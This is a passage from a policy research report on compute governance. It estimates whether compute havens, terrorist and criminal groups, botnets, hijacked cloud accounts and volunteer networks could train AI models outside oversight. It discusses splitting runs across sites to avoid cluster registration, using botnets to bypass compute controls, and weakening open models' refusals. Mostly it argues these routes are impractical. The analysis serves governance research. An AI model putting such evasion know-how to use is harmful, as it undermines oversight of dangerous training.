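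Host countries have a similar reason to keep AI rules light. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* observes that cloud companies are drawn to places with cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous incentives.

Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* approvingly calls Singapore and Estonia "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups, largely because of their taxes and business rules. Being a convenient place to register a company does not necessarily make a country a compute haven. Estonia, for example, belongs to the EU, so the AI Act applies there.

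The comparison fails mainly because AI training needs scarce hardware. An owner can change a ship's registration without moving the ship, and a bank can transfer money abroad in seconds, but a haven for large training runs needs thousands of advanced chips, which almost no country can make. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed its hardware. The exporting state can therefore refuse to supply a host that ignores evasion. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for such countries and that possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements.

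Withholding new chips does not remove those already in place. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this because, according to Morrison Foerster, it also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips after the original export, for example by starting to serve large Chinese customers. American officials would still have to learn of the change to enforce the rule.

The United States may also be reluctant to use its power over supply. Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. Brookings adds that if American AI companies came to depend on data centres abroad, the host states could gain leverage over Washington.

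### Countries outside a treaty

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a state that did not join would have no duty to register clusters or admit inspectors, so it could host a training run that members had banned. The draft does let members take escalating measures against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Members could use their control of the chip supply as a less drastic safeguard. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands all joined and stopped supplying outsiders, a non-member would have to rely on older, smuggled or Chinese chips. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricts its members' trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from selling certain chemicals to non-members. Such rules also give outsiders a reason to join. Tim Fist suggested to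 Transformer that conditional access to American chips could develop into a multilateral "chips-for-peace" arrangement.

This safeguard would weaken over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce the computation needed for dangerous AI, which would make a non-member's old chips more useful. Members would also have to stop their companies from renting computing power in non-member countries, or a ban would move training abroad.

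A non-member government would not need to distribute its own runs to avoid inspection, because inspectors would have no right to enter. Its foreign customers might still prefer several hosts, because one large site is easier for treaty members to find, pressure or attack. According to Brookings, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. A developer that spread its run over several countries could continue after losing one site.

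### Who would use several hosts

Chinese developers currently have the most to gain. They already rent a lot of compute abroad, and the November rule gives them a reason to spread it across unrelated providers in different countries.

Large American and European firms would gain much less from moving abroad. The EU and Californian duties apply to the model, so moving would not exempt a firm from them or from penalties at home. A binding cap on training would make countries that had not joined it far more attractive as hosts. But a firm that needed hundreds of thousands of chips would have trouble finding that many that were neither run by American operators nor subject to American export controls.

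Smaller companies could more easily find enough chips. Many providers could host part of a 10^24 FLOP run without noticing anything unusual. Few companies have a reason to hide a run of that size today, but the treaty draft would ban it. A legitimate company could at least pass a provider's identity checks, while a terrorist or criminal group would need a front company or someone to rent the chips for it.

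## Terrorist, criminal and extremist groups: budgets against costs

Several terrorist and criminal groups take in enough money each year to rent the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run, and a few could pay for 10^26. Estimates of their income are rough because the groups publish no accounts and most figures come from governments trying to shut them down.

### What the groups take in

At its peak the Islamic State ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria and got most of its money from taxes, oil and looting. In *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), ICSR, a London research centre on radicalisation, estimated that the group's annual revenue fell from as much as $1.9 billion in 2014 to at most $870 million in 2016, as it lost territory. The US Treasury estimated the group's 2015 revenue at about $1 billion, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

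Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, gets much of its money from Iran. A US Treasury official said in November 2025 that Iran had sent it nearly $1 billion that year, according to The New Arab's *US says Iran sent $1 billion to Hezbollah, vows to cut funding* (2025). The Israeli military put the transfers at about $2 billion over a year, roughly double the usual amount, according to Ynet's *Billions for terror*. Both figures come from Hezbollah's enemies and leave out its other income. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes continuing drug sales and a business network whose head siphoned off over $100 million in about six years.

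Estimates of the Sinaloa Cartel's annual sales differ by a factor of more than 20. US prosecutors calculated that the cartel sold $12.7 billion of drugs in the United States during Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's 25 years in charge, Arab News reported, which averages about $510 million a year. A Bloomberg analysis, reported by El Reportero, puts the figure at $11 billion a year. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Illicit financial flows related to cross-border drug trafficking* estimates that trafficking in cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine brought an average of $12.1 billion a year into all of Mexico between 2015 and 2018, with a range of $8 billion to $17 billion. Bloomberg's figure would mean that one cartel took in nearly all of that average, so the table below uses the prosecutors' lower figure. All of these figures are sales, and profits would be smaller.

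Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, links $395 million in payments over three years to the gang ALPHV/BlackCat. The data cover only what financial institutions reported and include some attempted payments. According to SC Media, the FBI says another gang, Akira, took in about $244 million between March 2023 and September 2025.

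A gang's total proceeds overstate what its leaders can spend. In *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the LockBit gang had extorted at least $500 million since 2019. The affiliates who carried out the attacks kept 80 percent, and the alleged developer, Dmitry Khoroshev, received about $100 million, or $21 million a year.

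Small extremist cells have very little money by comparison. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), a study from Norway's defence research institute, examined 40 cells that had plotted attacks. Half of them were entirely self-financed, mostly from wages and savings, and three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $500,000, according to congressional testimony by Levitt (2017).

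### Which runs they could pay for

The table compares these figures with the price of renting chips at October 2026 rates. It also includes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. One of the cult's leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion that year, so the percentages for Aum are shares of wealth rather than income. The older figures are not adjusted for inflation.

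| Group | Yearly income | 10^23 FLOP ($190,000) | 10^24 FLOP ($1.9 million) | 10^25 FLOP ($19 million) | 10^26 FLOP ($190 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2014 | Up to $1.9 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | $1.5 billion (total wealth) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Hezbollah, 2025 | $1 billion (from Iran) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 19% |
| Sinaloa Cartel | $510 million (US sales) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 37% |
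| ALPHV/BlackCat, 2022–24 | $132 million | 0.1% | 1.4% | 14% | 144% |
| Akira, 2023–25 | $94 million | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 200% |
| LockBit's alleged developer | $21 million | 0.9% | 9% | 90% | 900% |
| Small extremist cell | Under $10,000 per plot | Over 19 times | Over 190 times | Over 1,900 times | Over 19,000 times |

Every group in the table except the small cell could pay for 10^25 FLOP out of a year's income, but most of that income is already committed. The Islamic State, for example, had to pay fighters and run cities. Aum spent an estimated $30 million, or 2 percent of its wealth, on chemical weapons, which is a rough guide to what a determined group might set aside. If the others spent 2 percent of a year's income on training, the Islamic State and Hezbollah could reach 10^25 FLOP. The Sinaloa Cartel, BlackCat and Akira could reach 10^24, Khoroshev could reach 10^23, and none of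 them would come close to 10^26.

### What the money has to buy

These prices apply only if someone will rent the group chips. US law bans Americans from knowingly providing services to designated terrorist organisations such as Hezbollah, so an American cloud company could not legally rent them chips for even a small training run. A front company might get around the ban, but the group would still have to pay in a form that suppliers accept. Bitcoin accounted for 97 percent of the ransomware payments reported to FinCEN, and a ransomware gang would usually have to launder it before spending it.

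Buying chips on the grey market costs far more. The 3,200 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $160 million at about $50,000 each, more than any of the ransomware gangs in the table takes in a year. The buyer also has to trust its middlemen. Israel hid explosives in thousands of pagers that Hezbollah bought through middlemen, then detonated them in September 2024.

Staff may be harder to find than chips, because an engineer with the right skills can earn $300,000 a year legally. Engineers who joined would also have good reason to inform on the group. The US State Department offered up to $10 million, about 33 years of that salary, for information leading to Khoroshev's arrest. Khoroshev allegedly offered to work for the police if they would identify his competitors.

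A first training run needs months of trials beforehand, and many groups cannot count on operating that long without disruption. American authorities disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, and American and British authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. Reported payments to all ransomware gangs fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024. North Korea's hackers steal on a similar scale, but their government shelters them.

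Some groups manage difficult engineering in hiding. *Comparative analysis VNSA complex engineering efforts*, which compares projects by violent non-state actors, credits at least some of them with "genuinely impressive feats of engineering". The Sinaloa Cartel, for example, bought planes and submarines to move its drugs. But a trained model might never pay for itself, unlike a smuggling route, which earns money as soon as it works.

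### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme

Aum had most of what a group would need to train a model in secret. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties and a core of trained scientists, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to bring about the apocalypse. But its biological weapons failed. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it produced perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin, which had no effect on mice or on a member who fell into a tank of it. The cult sprayed the liquid around Tokyo anyway, and nobody appears to have fallen ill. A later attempt with anthrax also failed, most likely because the cult never had a dangerous strain.

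The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Bleek argues that such experience mattered more than money. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) puts more of the blame on the cult’s fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Members researched earthquake machines and bought land in Australia to look for uranium.

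Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin and killed 19 people with it in two attacks in 1994 and 1995. But an accident closed its main sarin plant before the Tokyo attack, and the cult tried and failed to hire Russian weapons engineers to restart it.

Police pressure slowed Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work less than it might have. In 1990, after police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. But when neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from the cult's anthrax work, police took samples and did not test them until after the subway attack. A group training a model would produce heat, noise and a large electricity bill, but not a smell that neighbours could report.

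Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes Aum's failure as evidence that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people claim. Bleek is more cautious, because Aum was one very odd group and later ones may be less inept. The lesson also applies only partly to AI, because much of the knowledge needed to train a model is public, along with working code. A developer can also see within hours whether a model's errors are falling, whereas Aum kept producing material it had little reason to think worked. A competent group with Aum's money would probably find a modest training run easier than a biological weapon. If the group wanted the model to help make such a weapon, it would still have to do the laboratory work.

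### Using a model that already exists

When its biological weapons failed, Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemical weapons, which were easier to make. A group that wants AI has a much easier alternative to training its own model, because it can use one that somebody else has paid to train.

Anyone can download an openly released model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and released in July 2024. Renting that much computation at October's prices would cost $72 million, so a group that spent $19 million on its own run would get about a quarter as much. Better methods since 2024 would make up some of the difference, but newer open models benefit from them too. The group could also adapt an open model to its own purposes, including by weakening the model's built-in refusals. Most adaptation takes far less than the 10^23 FLOP at which the treaty draft would ban it.

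Commercial models are often more capable, and customers don't need their own chips or engineers to use them. But the company can watch for misuse, close a criminal's account and give its records to the police. A group might accept that risk for tasks that look harmless by themselves.

A group that stole a leading model could use it without those controls. Ransomware gangs already hack into networks and copy data, though a leading AI company should be harder to break into than most of their victims. The thieves would need chips to run the stolen model, but far fewer than its developer used to train it.

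Compute oversight does little to stop any of this, because the developer has already trained the model, usually openly. Limiting releases, monitoring customers and protecting model weights are more relevant.

A group that could afford to train a model would rarely have a good reason to. A ransomware gang wants tools that raise its profits, and it can get them from existing models for almost nothing. Hezbollah could ask Iran for a model. Terrorists have mostly used cheap methods even when they had money. ICSR expected the Islamic State's shrinking revenue to have little immediate effect on its attacks abroad because those attacks cost so little.

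The main exception is a specialised ability that existing models lack. The revoked US executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and renting the chips for a run of that size costs less than half of what the September 11 attacks cost. Data and expertise would be much bigger obstacles than chips.

Some groups might also train a model for reasons that make little practical sense. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying to make biological weapons after repeated failures, and a similar cult might want its own AI as an object of faith. The same impractical thinking would make the cult less likely to succeed.

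### If costs fall or open models disappear

More groups could afford to train a model if training became cheaper. But if the cost of a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that costs $19 million to train today would take nearly seven years to come within a small cell's $10,000 budget. As long as developers keep releasing open models, those will improve too, and a group will still do better to download one than to train its own.

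A ban on new open releases would not change much at first either, because nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. But those copies would gradually fall behind. Suppose the best open model left after a ban had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. With the same threefold fall, matching it after four years would cost less than 2 percent of BlackCat's yearly income. Training could then make sense for a criminal group that wanted something better than the old models.

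Costs might fall more slowly after such a ban, especially if governments also restricted the publication of training methods. The group could save money by training an old open model further instead of starting from scratch. Even so, a ban would probably make compute oversight of small runs more important within a few years.

### A run small enough for one room

A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs 320 H100s. These would take up about 64 square metres, roughly a classroom, at the density of the 10 MW site that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. With a year to train, the group could do the same work with 80 chips, which would fit inside a shipping container. Such a run is also below the EU and Californian thresholds, so the group would not avoid any reporting duty by splitting it.

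Splitting the run across several sites would do little to hide it from the police. A classroom-sized site with 320 chips draws up to half a megawatt, which could attract attention. But Parshall calculated that a utility could almost always detect even 16 H100s on their own meter, so dividing the chips among 20 small sites might create 20 chances of discovery. Each site would also need premises, an internet connection and someone to keep it running.

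A group that holds territory has less to fear from the electricity company and could put the chips in one guarded building, unless it feared losing them all to a single air strike.

The treaty draft would give smaller groups a stronger reason to distribute training, because it would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Twenty sites of 16 chips could finish the same run in a little over 90 days. This would still break the rules, but inspectors might trace the purchase of 320 chips more easily than they could find the connection between the sites.

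For now, distributed training would mainly help a group that could not get enough chips in one place. Such a group might have to use small batches of chips from several sellers or hosts. Spreading a 10^24 FLOP run over eight sites would raise the rent from $1.9 million to about $2.9 million, which any of the richer groups could afford. A gang that hijacked other people's computers would have to distribute its training.

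## Botnets as training hardware

A botnet is a network of computers or other devices that criminals have infected with malware and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. A gang that cannot buy or rent advanced chips might see a botnet as free hardware. Using one would also bypass most compute oversight, because the gang would not have to buy, import or register anything.

*Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020) proposed a way for volunteers to train models on their own computers. It also warned that an attacker could do the same with hacked machines, much as botnets already mine cryptocurrency.

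### How large botnets are and what is in them

The largest recent botnets contain millions of devices, but most of those devices could not train a model. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had infected more than three million devices. Most were devices such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, which does not give an exact share. These devices have no graphics chip useful for training.

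Other botnets are similar. XCPE, which Google and its partners took down in November 2026, consisted of more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes, according to *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet Enrolled in 1.3 Million Boxes* (Hunt, 2026). *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the botnet had been linked to Videostrong, a Chinese maker of Android devices. Raptor Train, which the US government tied to a Chinese company, consisted of routers, storage devices and cameras.

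Botnets of home computers are more promising. The operators of 911 S5 allegedly infected millions of home Windows computers between 2014 and 2022 (U.S. Department of Justice, *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*). Some of those computers must have had gaming graphics cards. In 2026 Dutch authorities took down a botnet of at least 17 million devices, including computers, tablets and smartphones (Dutch National Cyber Security Centre [NCSC], 2026), as well as routers and security cameras (NL Times, *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers*, 2026). Neither source gives the number of each type of device.

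Published sizes also tend to exceed the number of machines an operator can use at once. SecurityWeek reported that Raptor Train infected an estimated 260,000 devices over four years but had about 60,000 at its peak. Some published sizes count IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and one computer may use many over time. Sality, a botnet that authorities disrupted in August 2026, had at most a million infected machines at any time but more than 11 million addresses over its life, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). At the same ratio, 911 S5's 19 million addresses would correspond to about 1.7 million computers at its peak.

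### An illustration with 100,000 graphics cards

Suppose a gang controlled 100,000 computers with strong gaming cards. In a botnet of 1.7 million computers, about one in 17 would need to have such a card. Each card can perform about 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of an H100's speed, and the gang gets 5 percent of that on average. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

100,000 × 10^14 × 0.05 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

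A data centre with 1,250 H100s could do the same work in the same time for about $8.2 million at October's rental price. The run would use four times the treaty draft's limit on training compute, but less than half the EU's threshold.

Machines that are switched off or busy account for most of the loss behind the 5 percent figure. If a home computer is on for eight hours a day and its owner leaves the graphics card free for half that time, the gang can use the card for a sixth of the day. Even if the card then reached the 40 percent utilisation of a good data centre, its utilisation over the whole day would be less than 7 percent. The 5 percent figure therefore allows for little further loss from other problems, the worst of which is memory.

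Conventional training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a card with 8 GB can hold a model of at most about half a billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for a model trained with 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 190 billion parameters, which would need the memory of about 380 such cards. The gang could instead train a half-billion-parameter model that fits on each card, but even training it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, would use only 1 percent of the available computation and produce a very weak model.

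To train the larger model, the gang would have to split each copy across hundreds of homes. Every card would pass intermediate results to the next one throughout each step. Low-communication training doesn't remove this traffic, because it only makes exchanges between complete copies less frequent. With a model of this size, a card working at normal data-centre efficiency would have to upload around 5 Gbit/s. A home connection that uploads 20 Mbit/s is about 250 times too slow. Researchers have found ways to compress such traffic, so the gap may be much smaller, but the gang would have to make these methods work on machines that disappear without warning. If each computer had a 99 percent chance of staying on for the next hour, there would be only a 2 percent chance that all 380 computers in a group stayed on.

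The copies of the model would also drift apart during training. About 260 groups of 380 cards would each train one copy, and extrapolating Sevilla's estimate to that many copies gives a penalty of about a factor of three.

Finally, the gang could not trust the results. Home computers make errors, and security researchers often study malware by letting criminals infect decoy machines. A researcher could use one to send back false updates and spoil the model. The gang could catch most bad results by giving every piece of work to two machines and comparing the answers, but this would halve its capacity. Checks that used less computing power would probably miss more.

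The table applies these discounts in turn. The last one is a guess at what slow uploads would cost after heavy compression.

| Discount | Equivalent single-site run | Rent for that run |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the 5 percent effective use | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $8.2 million |
| Copies drift apart (divide by 3) | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.7 million |
| Two machines do every piece of work (divide by 2) | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | $1.4 million |
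| Slow uploads (divide by 10) | 7 × 10^22 FLOP | $140,000 |

With a very large botnet and months of difficult engineering, the gang would thus save between $140,000 and $1.4 million in hardware rental. Llama 3.1 405B, which can be downloaded for free, took 50 to 500 times as much computation to train as the gang's model would.

Police might not act in time to stop such a run. The 911 S5 service allegedly lasted eight years, and Sality was hard to dismantle because its machines communicated directly with one another instead of through a central server.

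### What criminals earn from hijacked machines

Botnet operators already have easier ways to make money. YunHe Wang, the alleged administrator of the 911 S5 botnet, received about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022 by selling access to the infected computers' internet connections, according to the indictment. Criminals paid to route their traffic through these connections to hide its origin. The income averaged about $6 million every 100 days, at least four times what the illustrated run would save in rent. Selling connections also didn't require graphics cards, so even an old office laptop could earn money.

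A botnet operator could in principle sell access to the infected computers while training a model on them. But the two uses would compete for the same slow connections, and training would run graphics cards at full power, which makes heat and noise. Owners who noticed might remove the malware, and the operator would then lose a steady income for a model with little market value.

Aisuru's operators made a similar choice. Their botnet became known for record-breaking attacks, in which infected devices flood a website with traffic until it fails. By October 2025 they had overhauled it to rent out hundreds of thousands of devices as relays, which Krebs on Security (2025) described as a more low-key, lucrative and sustainable business. No comparable public figure exists for what operators earn from attacks. Krebs on Security also reported that AI projects were increasing demand for these relays,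 because companies that collect data from websites use them to look like ordinary visitors. Botnets may therefore already contribute to AI training by helping companies collect data, rather than by supplying computation.

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest alternative to training, since it also uses a victim's processor and electricity. It suits a botnet far better because each machine can work alone over a slow connection and a machine that drops out does not delay the others. Mining also earns money from the first day, while training earns nothing until the end and may fail before then. For mining to match even the $1.4 million in the table, each of the 100,000 cards would have to earn 14 cents a day, which does not seem difficult when the victims pay for the electricity.

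### Hijacked cloud accounts and AI servers

An intruder who takes over a company's cloud account can start machines with much better chips than any home computer has. These machines also have plenty of memory and fast links, so they avoid most of the problems of a home botnet.

The nearest recorded case to hijacked training took place in November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who broke into a customer's account at Amazon's cloud service. The intruder tried five times to start a more powerful machine, but Amazon had none free, so the intruder started one with eight A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100, at $32.77 an hour. A script left in the account appeared designed to train a 12-billion-parameter model, but it referred to a collection of training code that does not exist. The intruder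 shut the machine down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the intruder aimed to train a model or resell the computing power.

One such machine would take about 32 years to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run at 40 percent utilisation. Finishing in 90 days would take about 130 machines and cost the victims roughly $100,000 a day in total. Some thefts from cloud customers are already on a similar scale. In 2024 Sysdig, the cloud security company where Brucato and Clark work, estimated that criminals who resold access to existing AI models could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

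An intruder could try to spread the work over many accounts, since a large company might not notice an extra $1,000 a day for some time. But a training run needs its machines for months, and every account adds a customer who might check the bill. Cloud companies also look for misuse. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Amazon detected a cryptocurrency-mining campaign on hijacked customer accounts in late 2025. Miners who lose an account keep what they have already earned there, but a gang training a model would lose any progress made since it last saved a copy elsewhere, and it would need replacement machines to continue.

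Criminals have also built botnets out of AI servers. One reported in October 2026 mined cryptocurrency on more than 3,000 servers (Kenney 2026, *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers*), or more than 3,400 by another count (Tom's Hardware, *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*). If each server had contained one H100, they could have completed a 10^25 FLOP training run in under 90 days. Many were probably much weaker, but AI servers are a more serious source of computing power than home computers.

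Other operators have also chosen mining. Daily Security Review's *Attackers Exploit Open Source AI Framework Ray to Build Self-Replicating Botnet* describes a botnet that took over clusters running Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines, and used the most powerful clusters to mine cryptocurrency. These criminals had suitable hardware, with software for distributed computing already installed, but did not train models. In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* that intruders were also using companies' connections to AI services for mining.

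Intruders who use stolen computing power for AI mostly run existing models. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers had taken over exposed models to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* that hackers linked to China ran AI inside their victims' cloud systems, which reduced outside monitoring and saved them money. Hackers may therefore steal computing power to evade oversight even when they aren't training a model.

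### The missing case

There appears to be no public record of anyone training a large model on a botnet. The closest example is an advertisement that Morag (2026), in *Mycelium Framework*, found on a criminal forum in July 2026. The seller promised to turn infected machines into a shared network for AI work, and Morag had not seen a botnet marketed that way before. The network was advertised for running finished models, cracking passwords and similar tasks, not for training. The seller offered no proof that it worked, and Morag found no other trace of it.

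No case is publicly known, which is reasonable evidence that criminals do not commonly train models this way. Police and security companies take botnets apart and study their software, so they would have a fair chance of discovering a large training effort. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that nobody has tried, because DiLoCo dates only from 2023, botnets can run for years before anyone exposes them, and an investigator who saw busy graphics cards might assume they were mining cryptocurrency.

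A small effort on stolen cloud machines would also leave little evidence. A single machine with eight A100s can adapt a modest open model within hours or days, before the account's owner sees the monthly bill. Criminals who want their own model are more likely to start with one of these than with 100,000 home computers, and they would not need distributed training.

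## Volunteer and hobbyist networks

Volunteers and start-ups have trained large models on other people's computers several times, with the owners' consent. Botnet operators have apparently never trained a large model on the machines they hijack. The volunteers and start-ups usually publish their code, their results and a live count of the machines taking part. They have less to hide than anyone else who might use distributed training, but a government may struggle to regulate a network that nobody is in charge of.

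### The main public runs

Volunteers were training models together before DiLoCo existed. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a group in 2021 took 22 days on consumer hardware to finish a run that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. The table lists the main runs since then. Where the developers gave no FLOP total, the table uses the standard approximation of six times the parameters times the tokens.

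| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Contributors | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at a time, approved in advance | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved in advance | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all, open to anyone | 67.1% |
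| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 machines at a time, 330 in all, open to anyone with suitable hardware | – |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 chips that the developer rented | – |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the first three models on the same tests. Covenant-72B itself did slightly better on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6 percent after nearly twice as much computation in a conventional data centre. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and newer training data probably explains part of the difference. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark thought users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 was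 about as capable as a conventional model trained with a similar amount of computation, by Epoch AI's estimate, so training over the internet may have reduced its capability only slightly.

Each Covenant-72B contributor held a complete copy of the model on at least eight B200 GPUs and trained it for 20 minutes at a time. The contributor then compressed the changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them to cloud storage. A program called a validator scored each set of changes, checking whether it improved the model, and selected up to 20 sets for everyone to merge. Contributors earned cryptocurrency from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work.

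Pluralis-8B could use much smaller machines because the start-up Pluralis split the model into seven stages and each machine held only one (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). The machines compressed the data they passed to the next stage a hundredfold, so the slow connections that would hold back a botnet were less of a problem. The network processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster. The model's training error stayed slightly above that of a comparable centralised run, but the team stopped the centralised run after fewer than half as many steps.

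Orion-100B has the most parameters but was only a test of the system. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that the developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training after about two days because of the cost. At 20 tokens per parameter, a full run would have needed nearly 2,000 times as much data.

No finished run over the internet appears to have used more computation than Covenant-72B. A larger open run in 2026 does not use a volunteer network. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, is training a 535-billion-parameter model with computing power from the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run will take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. That is more than five times the computation used for Covenant-72B.

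### Who supplies the chips

Few hobbyists could have joined Covenant-72B, because each participant needed eight B200 GPUs, according to its report. Cruz, whose company is building a rival system, estimates that renting these costs about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and concludes that "almost no one can join". INTELLECT-1's contributors each provided eight H100s. Runs like these pool the resources of small data centres and of people who can afford to rent servers, often in the hope of being paid.

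Pluralis-8B came closer to the hobbyist ideal. More than half of the contributed machines used gaming cards, and most of the rest had workstation cards. But half of the machines had at least 504 GB of system memory, several times what a gaming PC usually has, so many were probably servers, either rented or in a small data centre. A large group of machines also left at the same moment late in the run, which Avraham and colleagues think could have been one operator's decision or a failure at one provider.

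Pluralis supplied much of the computing power itself. Only its own machines ran the first and last stages, which accounted for 30 percent of the network's theoretical speed, and it kept four machines on each of the other five stages. If those 20 machines were as fast as its others, Pluralis provided just over half of the network's theoretical speed. The whole network had about the same theoretical speed as 40 H100s. Renting H100s for the same amount of computation would cost around $60,000 at October's prices.

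People at home may be more useful for reinforcement learning, because their machines can generate attempts at a task without exchanging much data. More than 800 machines did this for INTELLECT-2, a model that Prime Intellect adapted from an existing one in 2025. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, though they are not sure that the decentralised training caused this.

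Investors have also paid for much of this work. By mid-2025 the leading decentralised-training start-ups had raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research, the maker of Consilience, and $20 million for Prime Intellect. This evidence suggests that start-ups and server owners supply most of the computation, with little coming from hobbyists at home.

### How far the networks could grow

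In a December 2025 forecast, Jaime Sevilla compared the growth of decentralised and frontier training runs. The computation in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the computation in frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. The decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller, but the gap would shrink fourfold each year if both trends held. Sevilla calculated that the decentralised runs would then catch up around mid-2031.

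To judge whether the growth could last that long, Sevilla looked for the largest networks that volunteers or paid strangers had assembled. The largest volunteer project was Folding@home, whose members lend their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Running for 100 days at that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what training GPT-4 took and twice the EU's threshold.

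Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's speed directly to AI, because machines training a model have to keep exchanging data, while a computer simulating a protein can work alone. But graphics cards have become much faster. Folding@home had about 280,000 of them at its peak. If the same number of today's strong gaming cards each ran at 24 percent of its theoretical speed, the average for Pluralis-8B's chips, the network could do nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

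Bitcoin pays its members, so it gives a higher upper estimate of the compute a network could gather. Sevilla values the equipment behind it at about $30 billion. Bitcoin machines cannot train models, but the same money would build a one-gigawatt AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. This estimate assumes that a training network could reward its members as well as Bitcoin does.

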